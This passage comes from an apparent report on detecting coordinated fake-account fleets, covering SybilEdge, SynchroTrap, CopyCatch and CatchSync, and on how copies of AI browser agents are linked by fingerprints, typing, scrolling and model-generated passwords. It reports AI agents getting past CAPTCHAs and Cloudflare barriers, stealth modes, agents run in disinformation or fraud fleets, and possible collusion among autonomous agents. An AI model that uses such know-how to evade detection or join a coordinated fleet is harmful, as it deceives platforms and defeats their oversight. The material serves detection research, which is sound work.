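Here *r*ₛ and *r*ᵦ are the probabilities that a fake and a real account would choose this recipient, and *a*ₛ and *a*ᵦ are the probabilities of the recipient's response (accept or reject) to a fake and to a real account. Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, so the odds that a new account is fake are 1 to 19. A new account sends a request to someone whom fakes choose 1.5 times as often as real users do, and who accepts 60% of requests from real users but 20% from fakes. If the recipient rejects it, the odds triple, because 1.5 × (0.8/0.4) = 3. Three such rejections raise the probability that the account is fake from 5% to 59%, and five raise it to 93%. If a recipient accepts everyone, *a*ₛ/*a*ᵦ is one, so a fake gains nothing from that acceptance.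 SybilEdge also gives less weight to recipients who have received few requests.

*Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020) describes a detector trained on three months of Facebook data and tested on accounts from the following week, none more than seven days old. For accounts that had sent more than 15 friend requests, SybilEdge had an AUC of 0.91. A version that used only the responses to those requests scored 0.80, and a simple rejection rate generally scored below 0.7. The paper notes that attackers can choose whom to approach but can't control how people respond, so the version that uses only responses is harder to fool.

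The researchers found that many of the false positives were real people who had sent large numbers of unwanted requests. They suggest that flagging such people may be desirable, which is reasonable if Facebook then limits their requests but not if it closes their accounts as fake. The test labels came from Facebook's other detection systems, so a fake account that those systems missed would count as real. The AUC therefore measures agreement with those systems and may not reflect how well the method detects the most convincing fakes.

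SybilEdge detects fake accounts through their contact with honest users, such as friend requests, so it works even when the accounts share no device or address. A fleet of AI agents that rents computing power sends no friend requests, so a cloud provider has no equivalent signal and depends more on shared cards, devices and addresses.

### Families, offices and shared addresses

The same links that expose a fleet also connect honest people. A family may share a card, a home address and a tablet. Employees in an office may share an internet address and use identical laptops. The fingerprint and the address are then not independent, so adding their weights overstates the evidence. Eckersley used cookies to detect identical machines behind one address. If the same fingerprint appeared with cookie A, then B, then A again, the visits probably came from two computers. This pattern appeared at 2,585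 addresses.

Addresses that change can have a similar effect. At the threshold of ten, 48 of EvilCohort's 116 clusters in the one-day test were false positives. The researchers suspect that many of these came from computers sharing an internet connection whose address kept changing, so that several accounts passed through the same series of addresses. Users of Tor, which hides visitors' addresses behind a common set of relays, could form a false cluster in the same way.

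The wrong clusters had nine accounts on average, compared with 370 or more for the malicious ones. A minimum cluster size would therefore remove many false positives, but would also miss small fleets. This suits a webmail service worried about mass spam, but a cloud provider that gives each new customer a valuable free trial may lose money even to a fleet of nine accounts.

The ratio of different browsers to addresses can also help tell the groups apart. Stringhini and colleagues took the logarithm of this ratio for accounts on two social networks. Honest accounts averaged 0.08, where zero means one browser per address. Malicious clusters averaged −0.85 because many addresses shared the same browser description. These clusters varied widely, so the ratio works better as part of a score than as a rule on its own. A company can also compare when accounts are active. *Uncovering Large Groups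 of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, by Cao, Yang and colleagues, groups accounts whose actions are loosely synchronized.

### Pooling data across companies

If an operator uses one device to open five accounts at each of 40 companies, all 200 accounts would appear only in records pooled across the companies. Some security firms sell a pooled view of devices, similar to the view card networks have of payments. According to a report by the research firm Gartner, quoted by Eckersley, one of these firms, Iovation, had a reputation database covering millions of PCs.

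A simple count of accounts would work poorly in such a pool, because honest people also have accounts with dozens of companies. Reports of confirmed abuse are more useful. If one company catches a card thief, the other 39 can examine accounts from the same device before they lose anything.

However, a larger pool produces more chance matches. An 18-bit fingerprint matches about 38 other browsers in a pool of 10 million, but about 3,800 in a pool of a billion. To keep the same accuracy, the companies would have to collect roughly seven more bits about everyone, or combine the fingerprint with details such as a card number or home address.

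That extra detail also makes the pool intrusive. Eckersley compares a fingerprint that is unique across many sites to a cookie that the user can't delete. The fingerprint also leaves no trace on the user's computer. Berke and colleagues found that attributes commonly used for fingerprinting can also help someone infer a person's age, gender, income and race. In their sample, older people and people with lower incomes had more distinctive fingerprints, so a pool would identify them more easily. People with common devices, by contrast, are more likely to match a stranger who has committed fraud. If companies share that match without checking it, one mistaken link could lead all 40 to refuse the person.

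## How are accounts caught by acting alike at the same time?

If an operator gives every account its own card, device and internet address, a company has few shared details to link the accounts by. But the accounts still have to do the operator's work, and if they do the same things at about the same times, the company can group them by behavior.

### Why fleets fall into step

Cao and colleagues built a system called SynchroTrap at Facebook to find groups of accounts that act alike at the same time. They speculate that these fleets act together for economic reasons. Rented machines cost money for as long as they run, and infected computers can go offline at any time, so an operator runs many accounts from the same machines while they are available. Customers also set deadlines. Someone who buys 1,000 followers specifies the account and a delivery date, so the whole fleet gets the same task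 in the same few days.

In one case, 450 Facebook accounts uploaded photos advertising diet pills. Over a week, they uploaded many photos from a small set of internet addresses, whereas 450 ordinary accounts uploaded theirs at scattered times from many more addresses. In another case, 1,000 accounts from an Instagram campaign of about 7,000 followed the same users in batches, paused, and started again.

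Agent copies that receive their tasks from one program would probably show the same pattern. Their actions may drift apart by minutes because some copies finish sooner than others, but SynchroTrap only needs actions to be loosely synchronized.

### How SynchroTrap compares accounts

SynchroTrap analyzes each kind of activity, such as logins or photo uploads, separately. It records every action as a user, a time and an object. The object is something the operator can't easily vary. For logins and photo uploads, Facebook used the IP address. For Page Likes, app installations and Instagram follows, it used the page, app or account that the fleet was promoting. Two actions by different users match if they have the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as one hour.

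The system then measures how similar two users are over a longer period, such as a week. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of matches by the number of different actions the two users took between them, counting each matched pair once:

*J* = *M* / (*A* + *B* − *M*)

*A* and *B* are the numbers of actions taken by the two accounts, and *M* is the number of matches. If two accounts take 100 actions each and 40 match, their similarity is *J* = 40/160 = 0.25. Similarity ranges from 0 when no actions match to 1 when all of them do.

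The system then prunes every pair of accounts whose similarity is below a threshold. Facebook keeps its thresholds secret, but the researchers timed the system at values from 0.2 to 0.8. A threshold of 0.2 would keep the pair above, while 0.4 would discard it. The remaining pairs form a graph, and each connected component becomes a cluster. To reduce false positives, Facebook ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. Its security team had found that almost all the accounts in larger clusters were malicious.

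The time window must be chosen carefully because honest accounts also match by chance. Suppose two colleagues share an office internet address and each log in 20 times a week, at random moments in the same 40 working hours. If logins up to an hour apart count as matches, about ten would match, giving a similarity of 0.33, which is higher than for the pair in the example. If the limit is ten minutes, about three would match, and the similarity falls to 0.08. A shorter window separates honest colleagues from fleets more clearly, but it also misses fleets whose accounts act further apart in time.

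Comparing every pair of accounts would take too much computation. Facebook had over 600 million daily users, which makes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ pairs. SynchroTrap compares only accounts that acted on the same object, such as an IP address, so an address with 1,000 users requires about 500,000 comparisons. A few addresses had more than 100,000 daily users, or over five billion pairs each. For these addresses, the system also divides the day into short overlapping periods and compares only the actions within each one. On a cluster of 200 machines, a day's comparisons for one kind of activity took a few hours, and combining a week's results took up to about 15 hours more.

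### What SynchroTrap found

In August 2013, the system found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in samples | Share that other Facebook systems had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page Likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 76% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 89% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | no earlier system |
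| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | no earlier system |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 98% |

Facebook's security staff estimated precision, the share of flagged accounts that were malicious, by inspecting random samples. The estimate is good evidence that few honest users were in the clusters, but it doesn't show how many fleets the system missed. The minimum of 200 accounts also excludes small fleets by design.

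The accounts used about 1.2 million internet addresses, fewer than two accounts for every address. Some addresses must have had many more, since SynchroTrap grouped logins by shared address, but a velocity check on addresses alone would have found little at the other addresses.

Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among the app-installation accounts that staff reviewed, 29% were fake, while malware had taken over 43% and criminals had tricked the owners of another 21%. Closing them all would have punished the victims, so Facebook instead challenged the accounts with CAPTCHAs or text-message codes and undid the actions that matched others in the cluster. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts were detected again, in some cases because the operator or the owner had passed the challenge.

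A weekly analysis also comes too late to protect a cloud provider's free credits. Cao and colleagues suggest using the addresses and browser details from each campaign to build faster filters against the next one.

An operator can weaken the signal by spreading actions over more time or more objects. The researchers argue that this raises costs and delays delivery, which is reasonable if the operator has a deadline. They also prove an upper limit on the number of accounts that could act on one object without detection, however large the fleet. With a week of one-hour windows, their formula gives about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the proof offers no practical protection. The true limit is lower, but calculating it is an unsolved problem in mathematics.

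### CopyCatch and a speed limit for groups

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier Facebook system that looks only at Page Likes. It searches for groups of at least *n* accounts that Liked the same *m* pages, with the Likes for each page falling within a set time window. Each page has its own window, so waiting between pages doesn't help an operator avoid detection. The system also counts accounts as part of a group if they match on most of the pages, so it can catch fleets that skip a few Likes.

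In effect, this is a velocity check on a group. The researchers illustrate it with invented settings, under which 20 accounts are caught if they Like the same five pages, each within the same week. An operator with 1,000 accounts can use all of them to Like the first four pages. From the fifth page on, no more than 19 of the accounts can Like the same page in a week, because a 20th account would complete the pattern. For 100 pages, the operator can deliver 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes at once, instead of 100,000. A customer who ordered 1,000 Likes for the fifth page would wait about a year. Facebook could not limit single users this strictly without annoying them, but the group limit should seldom affect ordinary users, because 20 strangers rarely Like the same five pages in the same weeks.

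Those figures assume that the operator uses as many accounts as possible on each page in turn. A cleverer plan might deliver more Likes, but how many more depends on a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and that remains unsolved in general. For realistic settings, the best known upper bound can exceed the number of Likes the fleet could give if there were no limit, so it doesn't help estimate the gain.

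Finding the largest such groups exactly would take too much computation at Facebook's scale. CopyCatch therefore starts from thousands of randomly chosen Likes and repeatedly adjusts the set of pages and the time windows to include more accounts. The researchers ran it on up to 10.4 billion Likes, using a cluster of more than 1,000 machines.

Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters and concluded that all 22 resulted from deceit. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 13%. Fake accounts were behind only five clusters. Malicious browser extensions caused 13, and the other four came from other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. So most of the clusters consisted of real people's accounts acting on one controller's instructions, often without their owners' knowledge.

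### CatchSync and lockstep without timestamps

If an operator varies the timing, the accounts' choice of targets may still expose them. In *CatchSync*, Jiang, Cui and colleagues use only the record of who follows whom, without dates. They found three million Twitter accounts that each followed exactly 20 users from the same group.

CatchSync plots every followed account by how many followers it has and how important those followers are, then divides the plot into cells. It calculates two numbers for each follower. Synchronicity is the probability that two random picks from the accounts it follows land in the same cell. Normality is the probability that a random pick from those accounts lands in the same cell as a random account from the whole network. If an account follows 20 others, and 18 of them are in one cell while the other two are each alone in a cell, its synchronicity is (18² + 1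 + 1)/20² = 0.815. If all 20 were in different cells, it would be 0.05. CatchSync flags accounts whose synchronicity is far higher than expected given their normality.

The researchers tested CatchSync on a Twitter network with 1.5 billion follows and on the Chinese network Tencent Weibo, with 3.1 billion. Five student volunteers labelled 1,000 accounts from each as suspicious or normal. CatchSync's accuracy was 0.75 on Twitter and 0.69 on Weibo. When the researchers combined it with SPOT, a detector that uses the text of posts, accuracy rose to 0.81 and 0.79. The paper's main reported improvements, 36% and 20%, are for this combination over SPOT alone.

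These scores are less impressive than they look, because the volunteers labelled only 173 of the Twitter accounts and 237 of the Weibo accounts as suspicious. A rule that called every account normal would have been right 83% of the time on Twitter and 76% on Weibo. Better evidence comes from the Twitter data, where an unnaturally large number of accounts followed exactly 20 others. This spike disappeared when the researchers removed the accounts that CatchSync had flagged.

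They also planted fake followers in artificial networks. In the largest network, accuracy was 0.96 when the fakes followed only their customers. It fell to between 0.76 and 0.79 when half of the accounts the fakes followed were ordinary or popular users, a tactic the researchers call camouflage. In *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, Hooi, Shin and colleagues present an algorithm designed to resist this tactic. On Twitter, it found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

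### Coordinated people and honest crowds

None of these systems tests whether a program controls the accounts. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) applied a general version of the method to five sets of Twitter data, linking accounts by shared usernames, images, hashtags, retweets or timing. They also had scores for three of the sets from software that estimates how bot-like an account is, and in two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores. The scoring software makes mistakes, but the finding fits what the researchers knew of other campaigns, such as one in which teenagers posted false claims about an election. A company that looks only for automation would miss groups like these.

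Coordination can also be harmless. On one day in October 2018, the largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found by matching hashtags had 404 accounts. All of them had used Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The app wrote the messages, but the accounts could have belonged to 404 different people who supported stricter gun laws. The share button on a news site can also produce identical posts from thousands of readers, and protesters often agree on a hashtag.

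*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) describes users who behave alike without having agreed to. For example, football fans all post when their team scores. A detector that looks only at timing may not be able to tell the fans from a fleet. Requiring a match in both timing and content, as Pacheco and colleagues suggest, rules out some honest crowds, but not people who react to the same event in the same words.

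A detector also needs enough actions to compare. In their study of timing, Pacheco and colleagues included only accounts with at least eight tweets and kept the strongest 0.5% of the links between accounts. A new cloud account may have done nothing except sign up, add a card and ask for a larger quota, and many honest customers do all three in their first hour. Timing is therefore weak evidence on the first day. It becomes stronger if the operator has to keep a hundred accounts active for weeks until their quotas rise, because each account then leaves a long record to compare.

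### Tests on accounts run by language models

Language models can reword every message at almost no cost, which removes the copied text that many detectors look for. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured the effect by adding fake campaigns to real messages from up to 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. Each campaign had five to 20 fake channels. A language model wrote their posts, most of which were ordinary news commentary, while the rest promoted an invented story. None of the fake posts were published on Telegram.

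The researchers scored each detector by its AUC for telling campaign channels from real ones. The detector that looked for identical text was perfect when the channels copied each other, but no better than chance (0.36 to 0.53) when each wrote its own version. The detector that looked for synchronized posting scored at least 0.95 when the channels posted within minutes of each other, but 0.42 to 0.54 when they posted hours apart.

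A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It had an AUC of 1.00 whenever each channel promoted the story four times a day, even if half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When each channel promoted a vaguer story once a day, the AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but on average no more than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. The campaign channels ranked above most real channels, but below the real ones that most resembled each other.

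Lowering the threshold to catch these quiet campaigns would hurt some communities more than others. At the threshold that found 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign to detect, the detector also flagged 17% of real channels. It flagged about 30% of those offering alternative views on geopolitics and none of the Israeli ones, though there were only eight Israeli channels. The channels at risk were mostly ones that repeat the same news agencies or each other.

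Antonakaki and Ioannidis then replaced most of the real channels with simulated ones, all played by the same language model. The meaning-based detector scored only 0.57 to 0.61, and catching 80% of the campaign meant flagging more than half of the other channels. This was partly because the campaign channels posted more ordinary commentary in this test, which diluted the signal, but mainly because the simulated background channels were so alike. By the detector's measure, they were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real ones had been, though nobody had told them to coordinate.

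This is direct evidence of trace correlation in what agent copies write. It also shows that the correlation exposes a fleet only if other accounts are more varied. The test was limited to one model, and the researchers chose when the campaign channels posted and what story they promoted. It measured how detectors handle text from a language model, but didn't test whether agents could plan a campaign themselves or adapt after detection. *Optimal and heuristic strategies* cites research in which agents reproduced the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. The same paper mentions concerns that coordinated agents could endanger democratic debate, but neither experiment tested that prediction.

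Evidence from agents outside a laboratory is harder to interpret. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes a small German-language wiki that thousands of agents edited over about six weeks in mid-2026. The agents identified themselves in posts as OpenAI models doing web research. The researchers grouped edits to the same page by time and compared the pattern with randomly shuffled data. The first result should not count as proof of collusion, although it looked strong, with a probability of about 0.0005 that chance alone would produce it. The paper uses the same data to demonstrate four pitfalls in this kind of analysis.

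Agents with similar tasks may also edit the same page at the same time without communicating. Whether they communicate matters to someone studying collusion, but less to a company looking for a fleet, since copies that never communicate can still have one operator.

Combining several kinds of evidence should help when each one is weak. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) calculates that using *M* kinds of trace lowers the detection threshold by a factor of √*M*. With four kinds, such as timing, content, targets and addresses, a group could be detected even if each signal were half as strong as it would need to be alone. The gain would presumably be smaller if the traces overlap.

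## How alike do copies of one AI agent look to a detector?

Copies of one agent can match in what they write and when they act. They may also run on similar machines, type and scroll in the same way, and make up the same details for a form. Four papers from 2026 measured some of these traits by recording agents as they used websites.

*FP-Agent* ran seven agents 1,000 times each on a test website, where they booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. It compared them with 56 students who did the same tasks. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, by researchers in Lille and Rennes, analyzed 1,383 visits by six agents, older automation tools and the researchers. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents through seven web pages 30 times each. Some pages contained small traps, such as a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel.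 Thirty people did the same tasks for comparison. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, studied the language model rather than the whole agent. They connected 14 models to a browser through the same software and tested whether each model's actions revealed which model it was.

In every paper, the researchers trained a classifier on some visits and tested whether it could name the agent or model behind others. They report the F1 score, which combines two measures:

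*F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

For a given agent, precision is the share of visits labelled as that agent that really came from it. Recall is the share of the agent's visits that the classifier labelled correctly. If precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.6, F1 is 0.72. A perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives averages over all the groups each classifier had to tell apart.

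| Paper | Groups to tell apart | F1 from machine and connection | F1 from behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FP-Agent* | Seven agents and people | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* | Six agents (some in several versions), automation tools and people | 0.993 | Not measured |
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, people and three web crawlers | 0.74 (encryption), 0.79 (request headers) | 1.000 (without crawlers) |
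| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models | Not used | 0.73 to 0.79 |

A high score means that runs of one agent resemble each other more than they resemble runs of other agents. A company would need this kind of similarity to link copies, but it doesn't show that the copies have the same operator.

### Machines and connections

*FP-Agent*'s classifier had an F1 of 0.80 across the seven agents when it used only browser attributes. Some of its mistakes arose because three agents produced exactly the same fingerprint on the researchers' Mac: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and Browser Use, an open-source agent. Atlas ran only on that Mac, so all of its 1,000 runs had this fingerprint, and the classifier labelled the other two agents as Atlas whenever they ran there. The 100% match between Atlas runs was measured on one laptop, and copies of Atlas on a hundred different laptops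 would probably have many fingerprints.

Cloud agents are a better test because they run on machines that the agent's maker chooses. Meta's agent Manus had the same fingerprint in 97% of its runs, so two random runs would match at least 93% of the time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had seven fingerprints, and the most common covered 64% of runs, so two random runs would match at least 41% of the time. The researchers think this variation reflects updates that OpenAI made during the experiment. The students had 57 fingerprints, and the most common covered 12.5% of their visits.

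Some of ChatGPT Agent's attributes didn't vary. It always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual number. The researchers in Lille and Rennes separately recorded the same screen size and core count. A website that linked visits by these values would have treated a team in California and a team in France as one operator.

The French researchers learned much less from internet addresses. Agents running on a user's own computer had that user's address. Two of the cloud services, Browser Use and Skyvern, sent visits through 35 and 34 different networks, mostly from addresses that a reputation service rated as good. A velocity check keyed to addresses would find few repeats in such traffic.

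The encrypted connection was harder to vary. Software can condense the list of encryption methods that a browser supports into a short code. The same code appeared in 98% of the connections from Browser Use's cloud service and in none from any other product in the test. The service reported from 2 to 64 processor cores. A company that combined all the attributes into one exact fingerprint would therefore see many different machines, but it would notice the shared code if it compared the attributes separately.

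Agents on a user's own machine were often using Chrome, so they had the same encryption code as a person using Chrome, and the code alone gave an F1 of only 0.42. The address alone gave 0.54. Together they reached 0.79, because each separated some agents that the other confused. Browser attributes alone scored 0.93, and all three layers together scored 0.993.

Kang and colleagues found that different companies' agents can look like copies of each other. Their Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical connections and request headers. Given either of these feature sets alone, the classifier never labelled a Gemini visit correctly, so its F1 for Gemini was zero. They suggest that the three agents may share infrastructure. A simpler possibility is that all three ran in the same kind of browser on similar machines, since developers who use such models often supply the browser themselves.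 Either way, a website that clustered visitors by these attributes would have grouped customers of all three companies together.

The order of encryption methods also divided the six agents into two groups. Kang and colleagues attribute this to hardware, because Chrome changes the order depending on whether the processor has built-in support for one of the methods. A fleet spread over two kinds of processor could therefore appear as two fleets.

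### Passing a barrier and escaping comparison

The researchers in Lille and Rennes also tested whether agents could get past common defenses. They put a test page behind barriers that included a filter on browser names, two CAPTCHA services, a computing puzzle and Cloudflare's free tools. Two more versions of the page combined several of these. An agent succeeded if it reached the page and submitted a form.

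The two agents that got past every barrier were OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and Claude for Chrome when it used the model Sonnet 4.5. Most of the others failed at a CAPTCHA that required them to find a button and click it reliably. ChatGPT Agent solved that CAPTCHA but got stuck at Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA, which never finished verifying.

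These results probably understate how strict the barriers can be. The local visits came from university addresses, which tend to have a good reputation, and the same visits might have failed from addresses with a history of abuse. The researchers also used the CAPTCHAs' default settings, and Cloudflare's bot blocking let through even simple scraping tools that identified themselves as scrapers.

Even the agents that passed every barrier were easy to recognize. With all three layers, the classifier identified every product almost perfectly, including OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome. This is possible because a CAPTCHA tests each visitor alone, while comparing visitors reveals more with each copy that arrives.

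Suppose a cloud provider puts a CAPTCHA on its sign-up page and an agent can solve it every time. An operator with 1,000 copies of the agent gets 1,000 accounts. If the provider also counts sign-ups that share an encryption code, a screen size and a number of processor cores, the first copy doesn't stand out, but by the thousandth the count is far above normal. The experiment recorded only whether individual visits succeeded, so it doesn't show how any of the barriers would respond to many copies of one agent.

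*FP-Agent* compared its own classifier with Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably did not detect it in the usual sense and may have blocked it because it identified itself. An operator committing fraud would not choose an agent that identifies itself.

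The comparison favors *FP-Agent*, whose classifier had trained on hundreds of visits from each of the seven agents. Cloudflare's tools ran on an unfamiliar site without such training, and they mainly target crawlers that collect web content. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid products. The result is fair evidence that a website with free, ready-made protection would let most of these agents in, but it is weak evidence of what a large payment firm or cloud provider could detect.

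### Stealth modes

Three of the six agents in the Lille and Rennes study had a stealth mode, which is supposed to make automation harder to detect. The researchers tested two of them with and without it, and stealth mode often made them easier to detect. Crawl4AI, an open-source tool for collecting web content, passed one CAPTCHA service and Turnstile in its normal mode but failed both in stealth mode. Browser Use's cloud service also failed two barriers in stealth mode that it passed without it. However, Crawl4AI got past Cloudflare's bot blocking only in stealth mode.

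One reason is that a browser describes itself in several places, and the descriptions have to agree. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed only some of them, which produced combinations that real browsers rarely have. The false iPhones in Eckersley's 2010 data were detectable for the same reason. Browser Use's stealth mode had a different problem, because it sent visits from data-center addresses with a poor reputation, while its normal mode used better addresses.

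If every copy in a fleet uses the same stealth software, they all have the same contradictions, which are strong evidence that the copies are linked because few honest customers have them. The classifier confused Browser Use's stealth mode only with Browser Use's normal cloud mode, so it still recognized the product.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

An operator can move an agent to another machine and change its fingerprint, but the agent still has to fill in the form. *FP-Agent* recorded 50 features of how agents and people filled in forms, and a classifier using only this behavior achieved an almost perfect F1 score.

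Typing was among the most informative signals. People held keys down longer, paused longer between them, and varied more than any agent. The average gap between key presses was 1.4 milliseconds for Manus, 5.3 for Browser Use and 9.5 for Skyvern. Other agents didn't normally type. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V, even when it claimed to be on a Mac, where the shortcut is Command+V. Claude for Chrome changed the contents of a field directly. It was the only agent that switched to key presses when the researchers asked, but the gaps between them were less than a millisecond.

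Many of these habits come from the agent's code, so all copies share them. When Skyvern enters text longer than 20 characters, it inserts all but the last 20 characters at once, then types those. Browser Use clears each field before filling it, so it produced about twice as many change events (signals that a field's contents have changed) as other agents on the flight-booking form. A person would be unlikely to do either by chance.

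The computer an agent runs on also affects its typing rhythm. Browser Use's code holds each key for 1 millisecond and leaves a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys. The researchers measured a hold of 10.2 milliseconds and a gap of 5.3, probably because the browser fell behind and then processed several events in a burst. Copies with the same code could therefore type with somewhat different rhythms on fast and slow machines.

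Agents scrolled in jumps, while people scrolled more smoothly and usually for longer. Some agents, such as Skyvern and Manus, often jumped straight to the part of the page they needed, and their repeated runs tended to scroll the same distances. Others scrolled down in steps, perhaps because they had to look at each new view before deciding what to do.

Mouse movement separated agents from people most clearly. An agent's pointer appeared where it was about to click, without moving there, whereas a person's pointer moved in curves. This may depend on how the agent runs, since Kang and colleagues reported mouse movement between clicks for their Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. They also found that the three behaved slightly differently, which let the classifier tell them apart even though their connections looked the same.

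Kang and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes when it used behavior, but the test pages made its task easier. Its features included which pages a visitor had opened and which tasks they had completed. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern all skipped the final exercise in every one of their 30 runs, and only Browser Use and the open-source agent AutoGen clicked the hidden button. Thirty visitors who all skip the same page form a pattern that would not be visible from one visitor alone. A normal sign-up form gives an agent fewer chances to make a distinctive choice.

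Behavior also takes time to collect. In *FP-Agent*, the classifier that used only behavior kept improving for about three minutes, while one that also used browser attributes levelled off after about one minute. Kang and colleagues found that connections and headers were more useful during a visitor's first few requests and that behavior became useful later. A cloud provider could use the connection to decide whether to show a CAPTCHA, then use typing and scrolling to decide whether to grant a larger quota.

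A classifier trained on one task may work badly on another. *FP-Agent* left one of its three tasks out of training and then tested the classifier on that task. F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 with behavior alone, but was between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser attributes added. The test visits came from the same three computers as the training visits, so the higher scores may partly come from the classifier recognizing the computers.

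### The model behind the actions

Two agents can use the same software with different language models. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' main experiment, all 14 models used the same harness, the program that shows a model the page and carries out its actions. Each model did 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. The classifier used 41 features, such as the pauses between actions, where the model clicked and how far it scrolled.

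Average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 for the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. Scores for single models ranged from 0.45 to over 0.95. The detector told models apart mainly by how long they paused and how much the pauses varied. The correlation between how often a model answered correctly and how recognizable it was was weak (0.14) and not statistically significant.

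These traces depend heavily on the setting. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with six models and a second harness. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on the other had an F1 of 0.10 to 0.21, about what guessing would give, but one trained on both harnesses again scored between 0.74 and 0.81. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, scored between 0.26 and 0.30.

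This makes a universal detector of AI models unlikely, but it gives a fleet only limited protection. Copies that sign up at the same website share the same model, harness and site, so they would not differ in any of the ways that defeated the classifier. An operator who mixed several products in one fleet would split it into smaller groups of similar copies.

Random pauses between the agents' actions greatly reduced the score of a classifier trained on normal visits. The score largely recovered after the researchers retrained the classifier on visits with pauses, because it relied more on what the models did than on when they did it. Retraining took about three seconds once the researchers had the data. A company would need more time to collect labelled examples, which it might get only after confirming some abuse.

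Short visits are a more serious limitation. Across the four sets of tasks, average F1 was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An event is a single click, scroll or key press. An agent that types its answers could therefore produce 50 events on a sign-up page, but one that pastes them might produce only a few.

The classifier was also poor at recognizing when a visit came from a model it had never seen. Its AUC for telling unknown models from known ones was above 0.60 for most models (0.5 is no better than guessing). For ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to identify once the classifier had trained on it, the AUC was below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. A company looking for fleets could avoid this problem by grouping similar visits without naming the model, but none of the four papers tested that.

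### Passwords and other invented details

Copies of an agent can also enter the same text. The AI security firm Irregular tested this in its study *Vibe Password Generation* by asking language models for passwords. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 the instruction "Please generate a password" 50 times, each in a new conversation. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times.

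Judging by the published list, two copies would match about 13% of the time. The 50 passwords form 1,225 pairs, of which 156 are identical. The password that appeared 18 times accounts for 153 of these, and three others that appeared twice add one each. If the passwords had been truly random and as strong as they looked, with about 100 bits of entropy, even one match among the 50 would have been practically impossible.

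Exact matching would miss most of the similarity in other models' passwords. GPT-5.2 repeated only one password in Irregular's list of 50, but 20 of the 50 start with the same seven characters. Gemini 3 Flash repeated none, but 41 of its 50 start with an upper- or lower-case K. A company could find these groups by looking for shared beginnings or unusual character patterns.

A careful website stores only a scrambled version of each password, made with different random data for each account, so identical passwords look different in its database. It would have to make this comparison at sign-up, when the user's browser sends the password. AWS already sells a check at that stage for passwords exposed in past thefts. A website could similarly check new passwords against a list of those that language models often produce, without storing anything that reveals a customer's password.

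Agents do choose passwords like these when they open accounts. In one example from Irregular, Atlas registered a new user on the discussion site Hacker News with a password that its language model had made up. A single example doesn't show how common this is.

Copies would almost never produce the same password if they used a random-number tool, and many coding agents can run a standard command that produces random characters. The copies might still choose the same length and format, but that is much weaker evidence. Agents don't always use the tool, however. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually did so with Opus 4.6 when told to "generate" a password, but made one up when the word was changed to "suggest". Copies with the same instructions would probably tend to make the same choice about whether to use the tool.

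Raising the temperature, which makes a model's less likely outputs more frequent, did little to vary the passwords. Irregular's main tests used a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, the highest value Claude allows, two of ten passwords were still the most common one from the main tests.

Giving each copy a different context might vary the output more. Every run in Irregular's test began with the same four words, which is the situation most likely to produce matches, but an operator might give each copy a different name, employer and reason for signing up. The evidence on whether this produces varied text is mixed. The simulated Telegram channels in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's experiment were far more alike in meaning than real ones, but copies can match in meaning without repeating a phrase. Irregular tested only passwords, so its figures don't measure how often agents repeat invented names, company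 descriptions or answers about why they need GPUs.

### A product or an operator?

The near-perfect scores come from small, orderly experiments. *FP-Agent* ran its local agents on three computers. The researchers in Lille and Rennes used two Linux computers for both the agents' visits and the visits that represented people. In both studies, the test visits came from the same machines as the training visits. Kang and colleagues had all 30 human participants use one of the researchers' laptops to protect their privacy, so the 30 people appeared on the network as one device.

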